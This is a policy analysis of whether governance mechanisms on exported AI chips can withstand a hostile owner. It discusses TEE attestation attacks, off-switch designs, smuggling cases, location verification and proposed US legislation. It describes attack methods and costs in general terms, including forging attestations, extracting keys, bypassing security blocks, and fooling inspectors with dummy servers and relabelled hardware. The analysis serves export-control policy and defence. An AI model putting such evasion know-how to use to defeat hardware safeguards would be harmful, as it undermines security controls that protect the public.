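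AMD similarly says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fixes for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about a method that researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck reported.

AMD's TEE is supposed to keep working even if a cloud company tampers with the motherboard's start-up firmware, but AMD doesn't promise that it will withstand a company that opens the server. Researchers have broken the firmware protection too. Tom's Hardware described a flaw called Fabricked that could let malicious firmware read a customer's protected memory and forge attestations.

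AMD has made at least one exception. In August 2026 it disclosed that someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the small security processor inside its server chips. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) again lists this as out of scope but provides fixes as an extra layer of defense. AMD could issue fixes because the flaw was in firmware, whereas the memory attacks exploit circuits already in the silicon.

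Anyone relying on a TEE should therefore check who has the machine. Intel tells them to understand how well the site protects it physically, and adds that owners can identify the machines they control. Companies that depend on TEEs have started to check that a machine is in a trusted cloud, or to accept only certain processors. The second signature in Rezabek and colleagues' scheme has the same purpose. These measures help a customer who can move to a better data center, but they only confirm the problem for an exporting government whose chips are in a hostile owner's building.

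### How TEE.fail affected Nvidia's chips

Nvidia promises more than Intel and AMD do. Nertney's paper, the company's July 2023 account of the H100, lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats the chip should resist and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. One stated goal is that a device placed on the lines to main memory, or on the link to the AI chip, should not be able to leak data.

Nvidia can protect data on its own link. The H100 changes a value in the encryption with every message, so identical data look different each time, and the receiving end rejects anything altered or replayed. But the H100 can run a protected job only with a main processor that has its own TEE, and that processor's maker is responsible for protecting the main memory. Intel and AMD leave the attack that Nvidia aims to prevent out of their security guarantees. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper would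 therefore expect protection that the complete server doesn't provide.

TEE.fail exploited this gap. Chuang and colleagues ran AI work with no protection while presenting a valid Nvidia attestation from a different computer. A forged attestation from the main processor hid that the Nvidia one came from another machine. Schneier on Security included Nvidia's system among those that people could no longer trust after the attack. That is fair as a description of the combined system, but the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip or forge an Nvidia signature.

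The attack on main memory probably would not work in the same form on an AI chip's own memory. The H100's memory shares a package with the processor, so an attacker has no slot to put a device into and would have to open the package, which takes a laboratory.

### What the attacks don't show

These researchers wanted to read secrets and forge signatures, and did not try to make a chip do work that a mechanism had blocked. Someone who learns every secret in a server's memory still can't run an AI chip that won't work without a license, unless one of those secrets unlocks it.

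The results mainly undermine mechanisms that rely on signed reports, such as location checks and usage totals, which can be trusted only while the owner cannot get at the signing key. If a regulator had each server's main processor collect and sign the usage totals of its eight AI chips, an owner with the right skills and $1,000 of equipment could sign any totals it chose. If each AI chip instead signed its own total with a key in its own fuses, the published attacks would not be enough to forge the totals.

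A mechanism that blocks work can be built without any secret on the chip. It needs a public key, which anyone may read, and a circuit that uses the key to check licenses. Eavesdropping doesn't help the owner, who has to alter the circuit, make it malfunction, or find a design flaw. The 2025 attacks therefore provide little evidence either way about license locks.

Chuang and colleagues mention that companies running TEEs often play down physical attacks by claiming they need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. Some do, but these three attacks did not.

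### Designs that expect a hostile owner

Banks have long used hardware designed on the assumption that an attacker may be holding it. One example is the hardware security module, a small computer in a sealed case that stores cryptographic keys, such as those that protect customers' PINs. Sensors in the case detect drilling, unusual temperatures or changes in voltage, and the module erases its keys before the intruder can reach them. To earn the strictest American certification, a module must react to penetration from any direction.

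These modules are sold commercially and have a good record, but the physical case is only part of the defense. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from an IBM module without opening it, by combining its commands in a way IBM had not foreseen.

A bank's module erases its keys when a thief opens it, so the thief loses what he came for. The owner of a governed chip may be happy to lose its keys, so erasure deters that owner only if the chip can't do useful work without them.

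FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", is designed to account for attacks by the chip's owner. The proposal puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, into a protected enclosure with the AI chip. All data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which encrypts them and checks that the work follows the rules. When sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes its secrets and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

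Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to go through a second processor. Heat, fast connections and false alarms are also problems, as they are for any enclosure for an AI chip.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie, who also worked on FlexHEG, proposes many small defenses instead of one strong enclosure. Thousands of security blocks each control a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or deciding which way to send a packet of data. Each block's allowance is zero when the chip is switched on. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the license issuer must sign. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and counts down as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

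The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The issuer's public key is built into the circuit, so the chip holds no secret to steal. Because the block stops by default, the owner can't keep the chip running by cutting it off from the internet.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie wants the design to stop a secret project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is for it to withstand a state that has the chips and attacks them openly.

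An attacker who edits the circuits would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working parts next to them. Petrie notes that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the features on an advanced chip. Suppose a better tool disables a block safely 99.9 percent of the time, each failure ruins the chip, and failures are independent. The chance of disabling 5,000 blocks without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150. At ten minutes per block, the work would also take 35 days per chip, and buying another chip would be much cheaper.

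This calculation depends heavily on the tool's success rate, however. A tool that works 99.99 percent of the time would succeed on about 61 percent of chips. Some failures might also slow the chip only slightly, since chip makers already sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off. The 35 days would still be a strong deterrent, unless the attacker could run many tools at once or find a faster method.

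An attacker might also avoid the blocks instead of disabling them. Petrie considers a program that uses only routes through the chip that no block controls. If the designers had left such a route open, the owner could use it on every chip by changing its software. He recommends checking the layout to make sure several blocks cover every route. The blocks also share a power supply, so one disturbance could affect all of them. He suggests detectors and random timing to make such an attack harder.

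The greatest concentration of risk is outside the chip, in the issuer's private key. Every block accepts licenses signed with that key, so anyone who stole it could unlock the entire fleet. Petrie suggests dividing control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. He would also mix several kinds of blocks on each chip, including some that don't use cryptography, so that one mistake would not defeat all of them.

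Ansari rates both FlexHEG and the off-switch as "requires R&D". These two designs fit the problem best, but neither has been built yet, and the evidence that they would work is only theoretical. Petrie himself says that new hardware takes years to design and make, and even longer to replace the chips already in use.

### Two hundred dollars a chip, or twenty thousand

With *F* again the cost of working out an attack and *c* the cost of repeating it on one chip, the average cost of unlocking each of *n* chips is

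*F*/*n* + *c*.

Suppose a hostile state owns 100,000 governed chips that cost it $30,000 each. If a class break, meaning one attack that works on every chip of the same design, costs $20 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat, it adds about $200 a chip, less than 1 percent of the purchase price. Early Nintendo Switch consoles were all vulnerable to a break of this kind. If each chip instead needs $20,000 of laboratory work, unlocking them all costs $2 billion, two-thirds of what the state paid for them.

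| Chips to unlock | Class break, $20 million once | Laboratory work, $20,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 million ($20,000 a chip) | $20 million |
| 100,000 | $20 million ($200 a chip) | $2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $20 million ($20 a chip) | $20 billion |

The two attacks cost the same for 1,000 chips, and beyond that number the class break becomes steadily cheaper per chip. A state that had a class break could also share it with other states. The chip-by-chip attack is also slow. If the laboratory work on each chip occupies one machine for a day, 100 machines would need 1,000 days to unlock 100,000 chips, which is most of an AI chip's three-year working life.

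Which of these prices an attacker pays depends largely on what they have to find out. If every chip contains the same secret key, a laboratory can cut open as many chips as it needs, extract the key once, and use it on the rest. TEE.fail gives a real example of a shared key. Secret Network, a blockchain system worth about $57 million at the time, protected its users' data with one master key, stored inside the TEE of every participating computer. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a single computer.

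If each chip holds a different secret, an attacker has to extract each one separately. This pushes the cost toward that of laboratory work, but only if each extraction is expensive. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an earlier generation of AMD's server processors, that extracts the secret seed behind the key a processor uses to sign its attestations. Giving each processor a different seed doesn't help much if the owner can run the same program on all of them.

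Even a physical attack can be cheap to repeat. The 100,000 chips would sit in 12,500 servers. If a mechanism relied on a key in each server's main processor, and extracting a key took 45 minutes, as in WireTap, extracting them all would take about 9,400 hours. Ten technicians working eight-hour days could finish in about five and a half months, with less than $10,000 of equipment. At $100 an hour, the labor would cost about $940,000, or roughly $9 a chip. Setting up each server would take extra time, but the cost per chip would have to rise about 2,000-fold to reach $20,000.

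Separate keys can also fail if verifiers don't check which machine each key belongs to. In TEE.fail, one key from one server could be used to produce false attestations for any number of machines, because the systems checking them accepted any key that Intel had certified. The regulator can prevent this by keeping a registry of the 100,000 chips and expecting a report from each one. An owner with one stolen key could then falsify only that chip's reports, and would have to extract the other 99,999 keys to falsify the rest. If the regulator noticed the theft, it could also reject that key, as Nvidia's attestation system already does with certificates that Nvidia has revoked.

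Even a lock without secrets can have a flaw common to all chips. A mistake in the design of Petrie's blocks would allow a class break, just as a shared key would, whereas editing circuits would take laboratory work on each chip. Rohlf's pessimism and Ansari's optimism are both reasonable, since Rohlf is mostly thinking of flaws in code that every chip shares and Ansari of work on individual chips. A state would look for the easier attack first, so Ansari's argument depends on the designers having left no flaw of the kind Rohlf expects.

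### How to find out

Paper estimates can't settle whether a chip's protections hold against its owner, as the fall from $170,000 to less than $1,000 shows. The most convincing evidence would come from open trials in which skilled teams attack governed chips for prize money and publish their costs.

The rules would have to give the teams the same resources as a hostile owner. Each team would receive perhaps 50 chips, the servers to run them, full control of the software, the design documents that a state could probably steal, and a year or more to work. Destroying a few chips would not count against a team.

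The trial should measure the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of repeating it. One prize could go to the first team that unlocks a chip, and a larger one to the team that unlocks 20 more at the lowest cost. If a team spent $3 million on development and then $400 on each further chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $43 million, or $430 each. An export official could compare that with the value of the chips. The result would be much more reassuring if a team spent $3 million unlocking one chip and never managed to unlock a second.

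Makers could start testing before any governed chip is ready for sale. Early testing matters because they can't repair a flaw in the silicon after delivery, as was the case with the Nintendo Switch. They could manufacture a small test chip with a few hundred of Petrie's blocks, and build a FlexHEG enclosure around an existing AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues have already asked for new tests of the components now on the market.

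Chip makers may worry that publishing an attack will help the people they want to stop. The organizers could publish the costs immediately and hold back the method until the maker has responded. AMD did something similar with the flaw in its security processor, releasing the first fixes in November 2025 and publishing its notice in August 2026.

A successful attack in such a trial would be stronger evidence than a failed one. Teams that could sell an attack to a government for $20 million have little reason to reveal it for a $1 million prize, and state laboratories would not enter. An unclaimed prize would suggest only that teams willing to work for that amount could not carry out the attack. The organizers could make the result more informative by raising the prize each year and by paying a well-equipped laboratory for its attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

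If several teams tried to break a chip's protections and none could get the cost of repeating an attack much below $20,000 a chip, an exporter could reasonably expect most of a hostile owner's chips to stay locked, even if the owner fully controlled the building. If one team got the cost down to a few hundred dollars, the exporter would have to assume that a determined owner could unlock every chip it bought.

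## What inspections of exported chips have found and missed

The case for tamper-evident chips depends on inspectors returning and recognizing what has changed. Inspections can fail because of diversion, in which the chips never reach the inspected site or are moved before inspectors arrive, or alteration, in which every chip is in its rack but the owner has changed some of them. Nearly all the public evidence concerns diversion, including cases in which inspectors visited and the chips were elsewhere.

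### Who checks, and what they look at

BIS conducts end-use checks, which are visits to confirm where exported goods are and who uses them. Its officers have no police powers abroad, so they depend on the host government. The chip and server makers also check their customers. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to take part in in-person inspections, according to GZERO Media. Nvidia calls its visits post-shipment verifications.

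Local salespeople at Nvidia and at Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, often carry out these inspections. Their employers reward them for selling, and reporting a missing rack may lose them a customer. GZERO, citing The New York Times, reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In October 2026, American officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

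BIS has no sales to protect, but it has few people. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) calls the agency "sorely underfunded", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has also pointed to staff shortages there. Neither AI Frontiers nor Transformer gives a number of visits per year. Without one, the chance that an inspection exposes a cheating owner, *p* in the earlier inequality, is a guess.

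Inspecting a large site takes a lot of labor even if the inspectors do little at each machine. The hypothetical cluster has 1,250 servers. If an inspector needs five minutes to find a server and read its serial number, the whole hall takes about 104 hours, or six and a half working days for a team of two. Opening the servers to look at the chips would take far longer and interrupt the customers' work.

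Remote video inspections are cheaper than on-site ones. An auditor can direct someone with a camera around the data hall and ask to see particular racks. But video is easier to stage than a visit, and an owner could now generate a false feed with AI, as the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Because on-site inspections cost so much, IAPS would reserve them for high-risk exports.

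### The Super Micro charges

The Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases. In one, GZERO reports, it charged Super Micro employees with illegally routing $510 million worth of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The smugglers allegedly used "dummy servers" to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

The hairdryer was probably for warming the glue on the labels so that they would peel off without tearing. An inspector who read a genuine label on a dummy would find a serial number that matched the list. In the sampling formula for tamper checks, the test would have a sensitivity of zero, so reading the label on every machine in the building would detect no more dummies than reading ten.

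These are charges, and GZERO still described the conduct as alleged in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that three people tied to an unnamed California company were charged with conspiring to smuggle "billions of dollars" of servers. This is probably the same case, since Super Micro has its headquarters in California. The "billions" and the $510 million could both be right, because a conspiracy charge can cover everything that people bought or planned to send, while the $510 million describes servers that allegedly went to China. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts sales of smuggled chips at $2.5 billion. If that number comes from the same charges, it would include the $510 million, and adding the two would count those servers twice.

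In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers into China. The servers were worth about $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 940 servers, which would hold about 7,500 chips at eight per server. The defendants allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that such machines were too big to smuggle.

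An inspector could have caught the dummies by sending each machine a fresh random number and having the chip sign it with the private key that Nvidia's data-center chips carry. A dummy has no key, so it can't produce the signature. A careful smuggler might forward the number over the internet to the real server in China and return its signature, so the inspector would also have to time the reply.

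Checking a site's electricity supply is a cheaper way to detect diversion. At 10 kilowatts each, 940 working servers would draw about 9.4 megawatts before cooling, while dummy servers would draw almost nothing. A seller could ask for the building's electricity contract before shipping anything. If the site has a two-megawatt connection, most of the servers can't run there, and the buyer must plan to put them somewhere else.

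### What turned up without an inspection

Much of the public evidence on diversion comes from customs records, court cases and journalists. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly removed Nvidia labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). In a case like that, inspectors who went to the address on the export documents would not have found the servers.

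The Justice Department's cases concern large consignments, but small ones also get through. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, or about $268,000 each, half the price of one of the Taiwanese servers. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips named in public documents and says its totals are almost certainly too low.

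Estimates of the whole trade are much higher. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET interview, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 clusters the size of the hypothetical one. CNAS's estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so an estimate like this could be wrong by a large factor.

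American officials have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, Reuters found in 2025 (Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025)). A hidden tracker works during the journey, before the buyer has custody and time to search the crate. It is useful for building a criminal case against one smuggler, but officials have to suspect the shipment first.

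### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows that a suspicion can take a long time to have consequences. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in 2023, which gave it priority access to new chips. The dates of the official inquiry come from MeriTalk's report on a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on November 17, 2026.

| Date | Event |
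|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Commerce agents and Singaporean authorities make an on-site check and interview an executive; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list |
| After June 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| November 2026 | The two departments publish their account, amid criticism that they acted too slowly |
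| By early December 2026 | Washington has put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist |

Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. That total includes chips that may not have been diverted. El Español, citing Reuters, reports that a Megaspeed executive allegedly arranged shipments worth at least $7.5 billion to Chinese companies. The alleged shipments are worth more than the imports, so the two figures must cover different goods or different years. Nobody has proved the diversion or its size in court.

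In the June 2025 check, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned the executive, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, according to The Korea Times. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, later said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia "did not even enter Singapore" and passed through it only on paper on their way to other countries. If he is right, the officials could read invoices and ask questions at the Singapore office, but there were no chips there to count. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations and whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another destination.

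The visit did have an effect, since Nvidia stopped selling to the company in the same month. But a no-sell list bars only the named company, and the people behind it can buy through another one. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts that in late 2026 Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center reportedly linked to the former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the servers, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*), months after the no-sell decision. If the reported link is correct, the buyer soon found another way to get Nvidia's chips.

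Huang had said that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. By December 3, 2026, Vietnamese headlines were reporting that he had conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. GZERO reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which suggests that the company is not fully confident in its inspections.

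### What a timed reply can show

A remote location check could cover every chip each week without anyone traveling. The verifier sets up "landmark" servers in known places and times the chip's signed replies. For each millisecond of round trip, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers from the server. Satellite positioning would work less well because the signals often don't get through a data center's walls and an owner can fake them.

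Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, across the water from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore usually gets an answer from them within 2 milliseconds. If smugglers take one of them to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, its answer will take at least about 25 milliseconds. After one reply that slow, the company can no longer show that the chip is in Johor, but the reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because a slow network in Johor could cause the same delay.

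According to AI Frontiers, an owner who delayed the replies to every landmark could make it seem that a chip might be anywhere on Earth, but that would itself look suspicious. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also increases its possible distance from a landmark, by 300 kilometers if signing takes 2 milliseconds and the verifier doesn't know this.

The method is harder to use near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a landmark in the city must receive the whole reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Vietnam is one of the routes C4ADS documented. A landmark in the same data center as the chips would solve the problem, but someone would have to make sure the owner doesn't move it.

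Location verification would cost little. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about the value of 23 of the smuggled Taiwanese servers. The chips already have the necessary key and network connection, so Nvidia would mainly have to issue a firmware update, which might cost less than $1 million. Researchers have already demonstrated the technique on H100s, using servers rented from Google.

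CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compared methods of tracking exported chips by whether others can verify them, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily a regulator can repeat them. Timed replies did better than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail in chips, and they were cheaper than visits as the number of chips grew. CSET therefore recommended timed replies, with a small number of physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warned that timed replies have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

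Timed replies would have made the dummy servers much less useful, because a dummy can't sign a reply and a real server in Shanghai can't answer quickly enough to pass for one in Malaysia. The smuggler would have to extract the key from each chip and leave it in the approved building, which is the attack that O'Gara and colleagues described. Visits would still be useful because they can expose a key left in the building without its chip, which a timed reply would miss.

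Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it, so location checks miss a barred tenant. They would also miss a disabled license lock if the chip's key still worked.

A chip's failure to respond is also hard to interpret. If 500,000 exported chips had to respond every week and 1 percent failed to, because of faults, network trouble or air gaps, there would be 5,000 chips to explain. A few hundred of them might be on their way to China. The checks would give BIS a much better list of places to visit, but it is short of inspectors and might not get to them all.

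It therefore matters who keeps the records. Chips change hands, and a reseller that has broken the rules will not report itself. CSET wants one body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, to know where each chip should be for as long as it is in use. It proposes that an independent company certified by BIS run the landmark servers. CNAS (2025) had suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice for every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. A complete list would also let inspectors draw unbiased samples for tamper inspections.

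### Nvidia's tracking tool

In 2025, Nvidia introduced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which data centers install on their servers to monitor their AI chips, including measures such as temperature, power use and errors. It was optional at first, and Nvidia described it as a way for customers to manage their equipment. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

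The software takes readings from each chip, including its network delay, and signs them with a certificate that Nvidia built in at the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Register. An owner who copied another chip's serial number would not have the right certificate.

How much this proves against a hostile owner depends on which machine measures the delay. In the landmark scheme, the distant server times the reply, so the owner can only make the delay longer. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, Nvidia's software measures the delay in its own communication with Nvidia's servers. If the measurement happens on the customer's machine, a hostile customer might be able to feed in a false, shorter delay and have the chip sign it. Nvidia could prevent this by timing the replies on its own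 servers.

Accounts also differ on where the data go. CafeF reports that the signed readings go to an Nvidia verification server. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as saying that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock. Nvidia said early on that the software sends readings to a portal on Nvidia's cloud, where the customer manages them. The disagreement may therefore be about whether Nvidia is allowed to look at data that customers store on its systems.

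In either case, a smuggler can avoid the tool by not installing it. The 100,000 chips it covers are all held by customers who agreed to run it. The requirement could still expose diversion if Nvidia compared the chips that report with those it has sold to each neocloud and asked about any difference. But the requirement leaves out distributors and shell companies that buy servers without running a cloud. According to IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer, smuggling usually goes through such companies, which relabel the chips, ship them to China and disappear.

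### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. By November 2026, the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defense bill, although the administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). By December 4, according to Eastland, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to the final version, which had changed little and still awaited a vote.

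The fullest version available is an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It covers exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could accept audits, timed replies, or any other method that gives it significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies.

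Another option would let an American company attest that all its chips are accounted for, provided that it keeps continuous and secure control of them and runs them, supervises repairs and disposes of them itself. These conditions are close to a legal definition of custody. The attestation would substitute for a device on the chip, which is sensible if the company is trustworthy.

The audits may be weaker than they sound. Rehman, who has no legal background, noticed that the March 2026 text called them "periodic", which allows a fixed timetable. The June text still did. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move evidence off the site before the auditors arrive. An owner who had sold 200 servers could also borrow 200 for the week of the audit. Commerce could prevent this by requiring in its regulations that audits happen at short notice.

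The amendment also limits what Commerce can demand. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would make a chip stop working in the wrong country), or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The mechanisms would therefore report a diversion but leave the chip running, and an owner outside the reach of American law could ignore the report.

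The law addresses tampering at a later stage. The final rule may require reports to BIS of evidence that someone has tried to disable, spoof or get around a mechanism. Commerce must also study how well the possible methods resist tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That means estimating the cost of repeating an attack, which nobody has yet measured on AI chips. The table shows the timetable if the law takes effect at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged.

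| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report on which mechanisms to require | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Mechanisms compulsory for exports | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First study of tampering and stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms compulsory, if Commerce wants them | 2 years after the study | End of 2030 |

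If chips last three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, one exported at the start of 2027 would be worn out before the last of these dates. Nvidia may need less time for the location checks, judging by a private assurance that it gave Representative Foster but, according to Newsroom America, never put in writing.

### Chips that stayed and changed

No publicly known case involves an owner who kept its AI chips at the inspected site and altered them to defeat a governance mechanism. The closest is the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that labels were moved to hide that the real servers were gone.

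This is weak evidence that owners don't alter chips. The AI chips on sale lack the license locks that off-switch designs propose, so owners have had little to gain by attacking them. An owner who dislikes Fleet Intelligence can remove the software without touching the hardware. Smugglers have also had an easier option, since vendors in China can sell the chips openly once they arrive, beyond the reach of American law.

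The visits that officials and companies have described would probably not have found an altered chip. Inspectors who only confirm that servers are present and read their labels have almost no chance of recognizing a chip that a laboratory has opened and resealed, so a report of no altered chips is little evidence that a site has none.

| Check | Chips diverted elsewhere | Chips present but altered |
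|---|---|---|
| Counting servers and reading labels | Finds empty racks; misses dummies with genuine labels | Finds only obvious damage |
| Signed reply with a time limit | Finds chips that are too far away or silent | Finds nothing if the key still works |
| Power use against declared servers | Finds large shortfalls | Finds nothing |
| Trade records and hidden trackers | Can show the route and the buyer | Finds nothing |
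| Laboratory examination of a random sample | Finds missing chips if the list is complete | Finds attacks that leave marks |

If location checks become compulsory, diversion will cost more, and some owners may find it cheaper to alter chips in the approved building. Governed chips with real limits on their use would also give owners a reason to alter them there. Inspectors would then need to open servers and take some chips to a laboratory. Unless X-rays were enough, they would have to cut the chips up, and doing that to the 300 chips in the earlier sampling example would destroy about $9 million of hardware at $30,000 each. A host government would have to let foreign officials take chips out of a working data center, which is much more than Singapore had to allow in June 2025.

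## What happens when the importing state is the adversary

American officials inspected Megaspeed in 2025 with help from Singapore's government and still could not establish where the chips had gone. A government that wants the chips' mechanisms defeated would not help. This problem now applies to China because Chinese companies hold American AI chips under license, although nobody has shown that Beijing has tried to defeat a mechanism on any of them.

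### What a state adds to a hostile company

A company that turns inspectors away may face a lawsuit or a visit from the local police, but not if its government has forbidden the inspection.

A state can also use its laws to compel companies to help it and to obstruct foreign investigations, as Chinese law allows. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. An agency could order a cloud company to lend it 200 servers for a month, and the engineer who unplugged them could not legally tell Nvidia. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China, probably including door logs and camera footage, to foreign courts or police without official approval. American prosecutors could charge the company's managers, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

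A state can also take the chips. China's defense mobilization law lets the government requisition civilian property in an emergency, so a cloud company with a good record could lose its cluster to a military laboratory within days.

But a state can have more to lose than any single company, because an exporting government can punish all of that state's companies for what happened at one. If Beijing closed one data center to inspectors, Washington could stop sales to every Chinese buyer. How much that would hurt depends on how badly China wants more American chips.

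### The licensed chips

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department records on sales of two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Commerce approved 879,000 of them for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that the companies wanted to sell, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000, or 31 percent. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* adds that only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, then withdrew them and relisted them in June.

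Far fewer chips arrived than Washington had approved. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, the size of the hypothetical cluster. Business Today reports that Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it halted all shipments there, including approved ones. At January's price of about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved.

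One approved buyer, New Matrix, may not have had a data center. The New York Times went to its listed address northwest of Beijing and found an empty building. The property managers had no record of New Matrix, and the company's owners had ties to a private equity firm that Washington had put on a restriction list in 2024, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. A visit before approval would have raised the same doubts about whether the company had a data center.

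### What the license conditions ask for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now decides case by case if the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips and the buyer.

Several conditions protect American supply. For example, the total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Other conditions require the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes, name any Chinese or other listed customers who will use them remotely, and describe how the buyer screens its customers. A buyer that rents out computing time needs permission from BIS to give models trained on the chips to anyone undisclosed.

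The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, but a description of guards and locked cages is little help in judging whether the buyer itself might open the chips.

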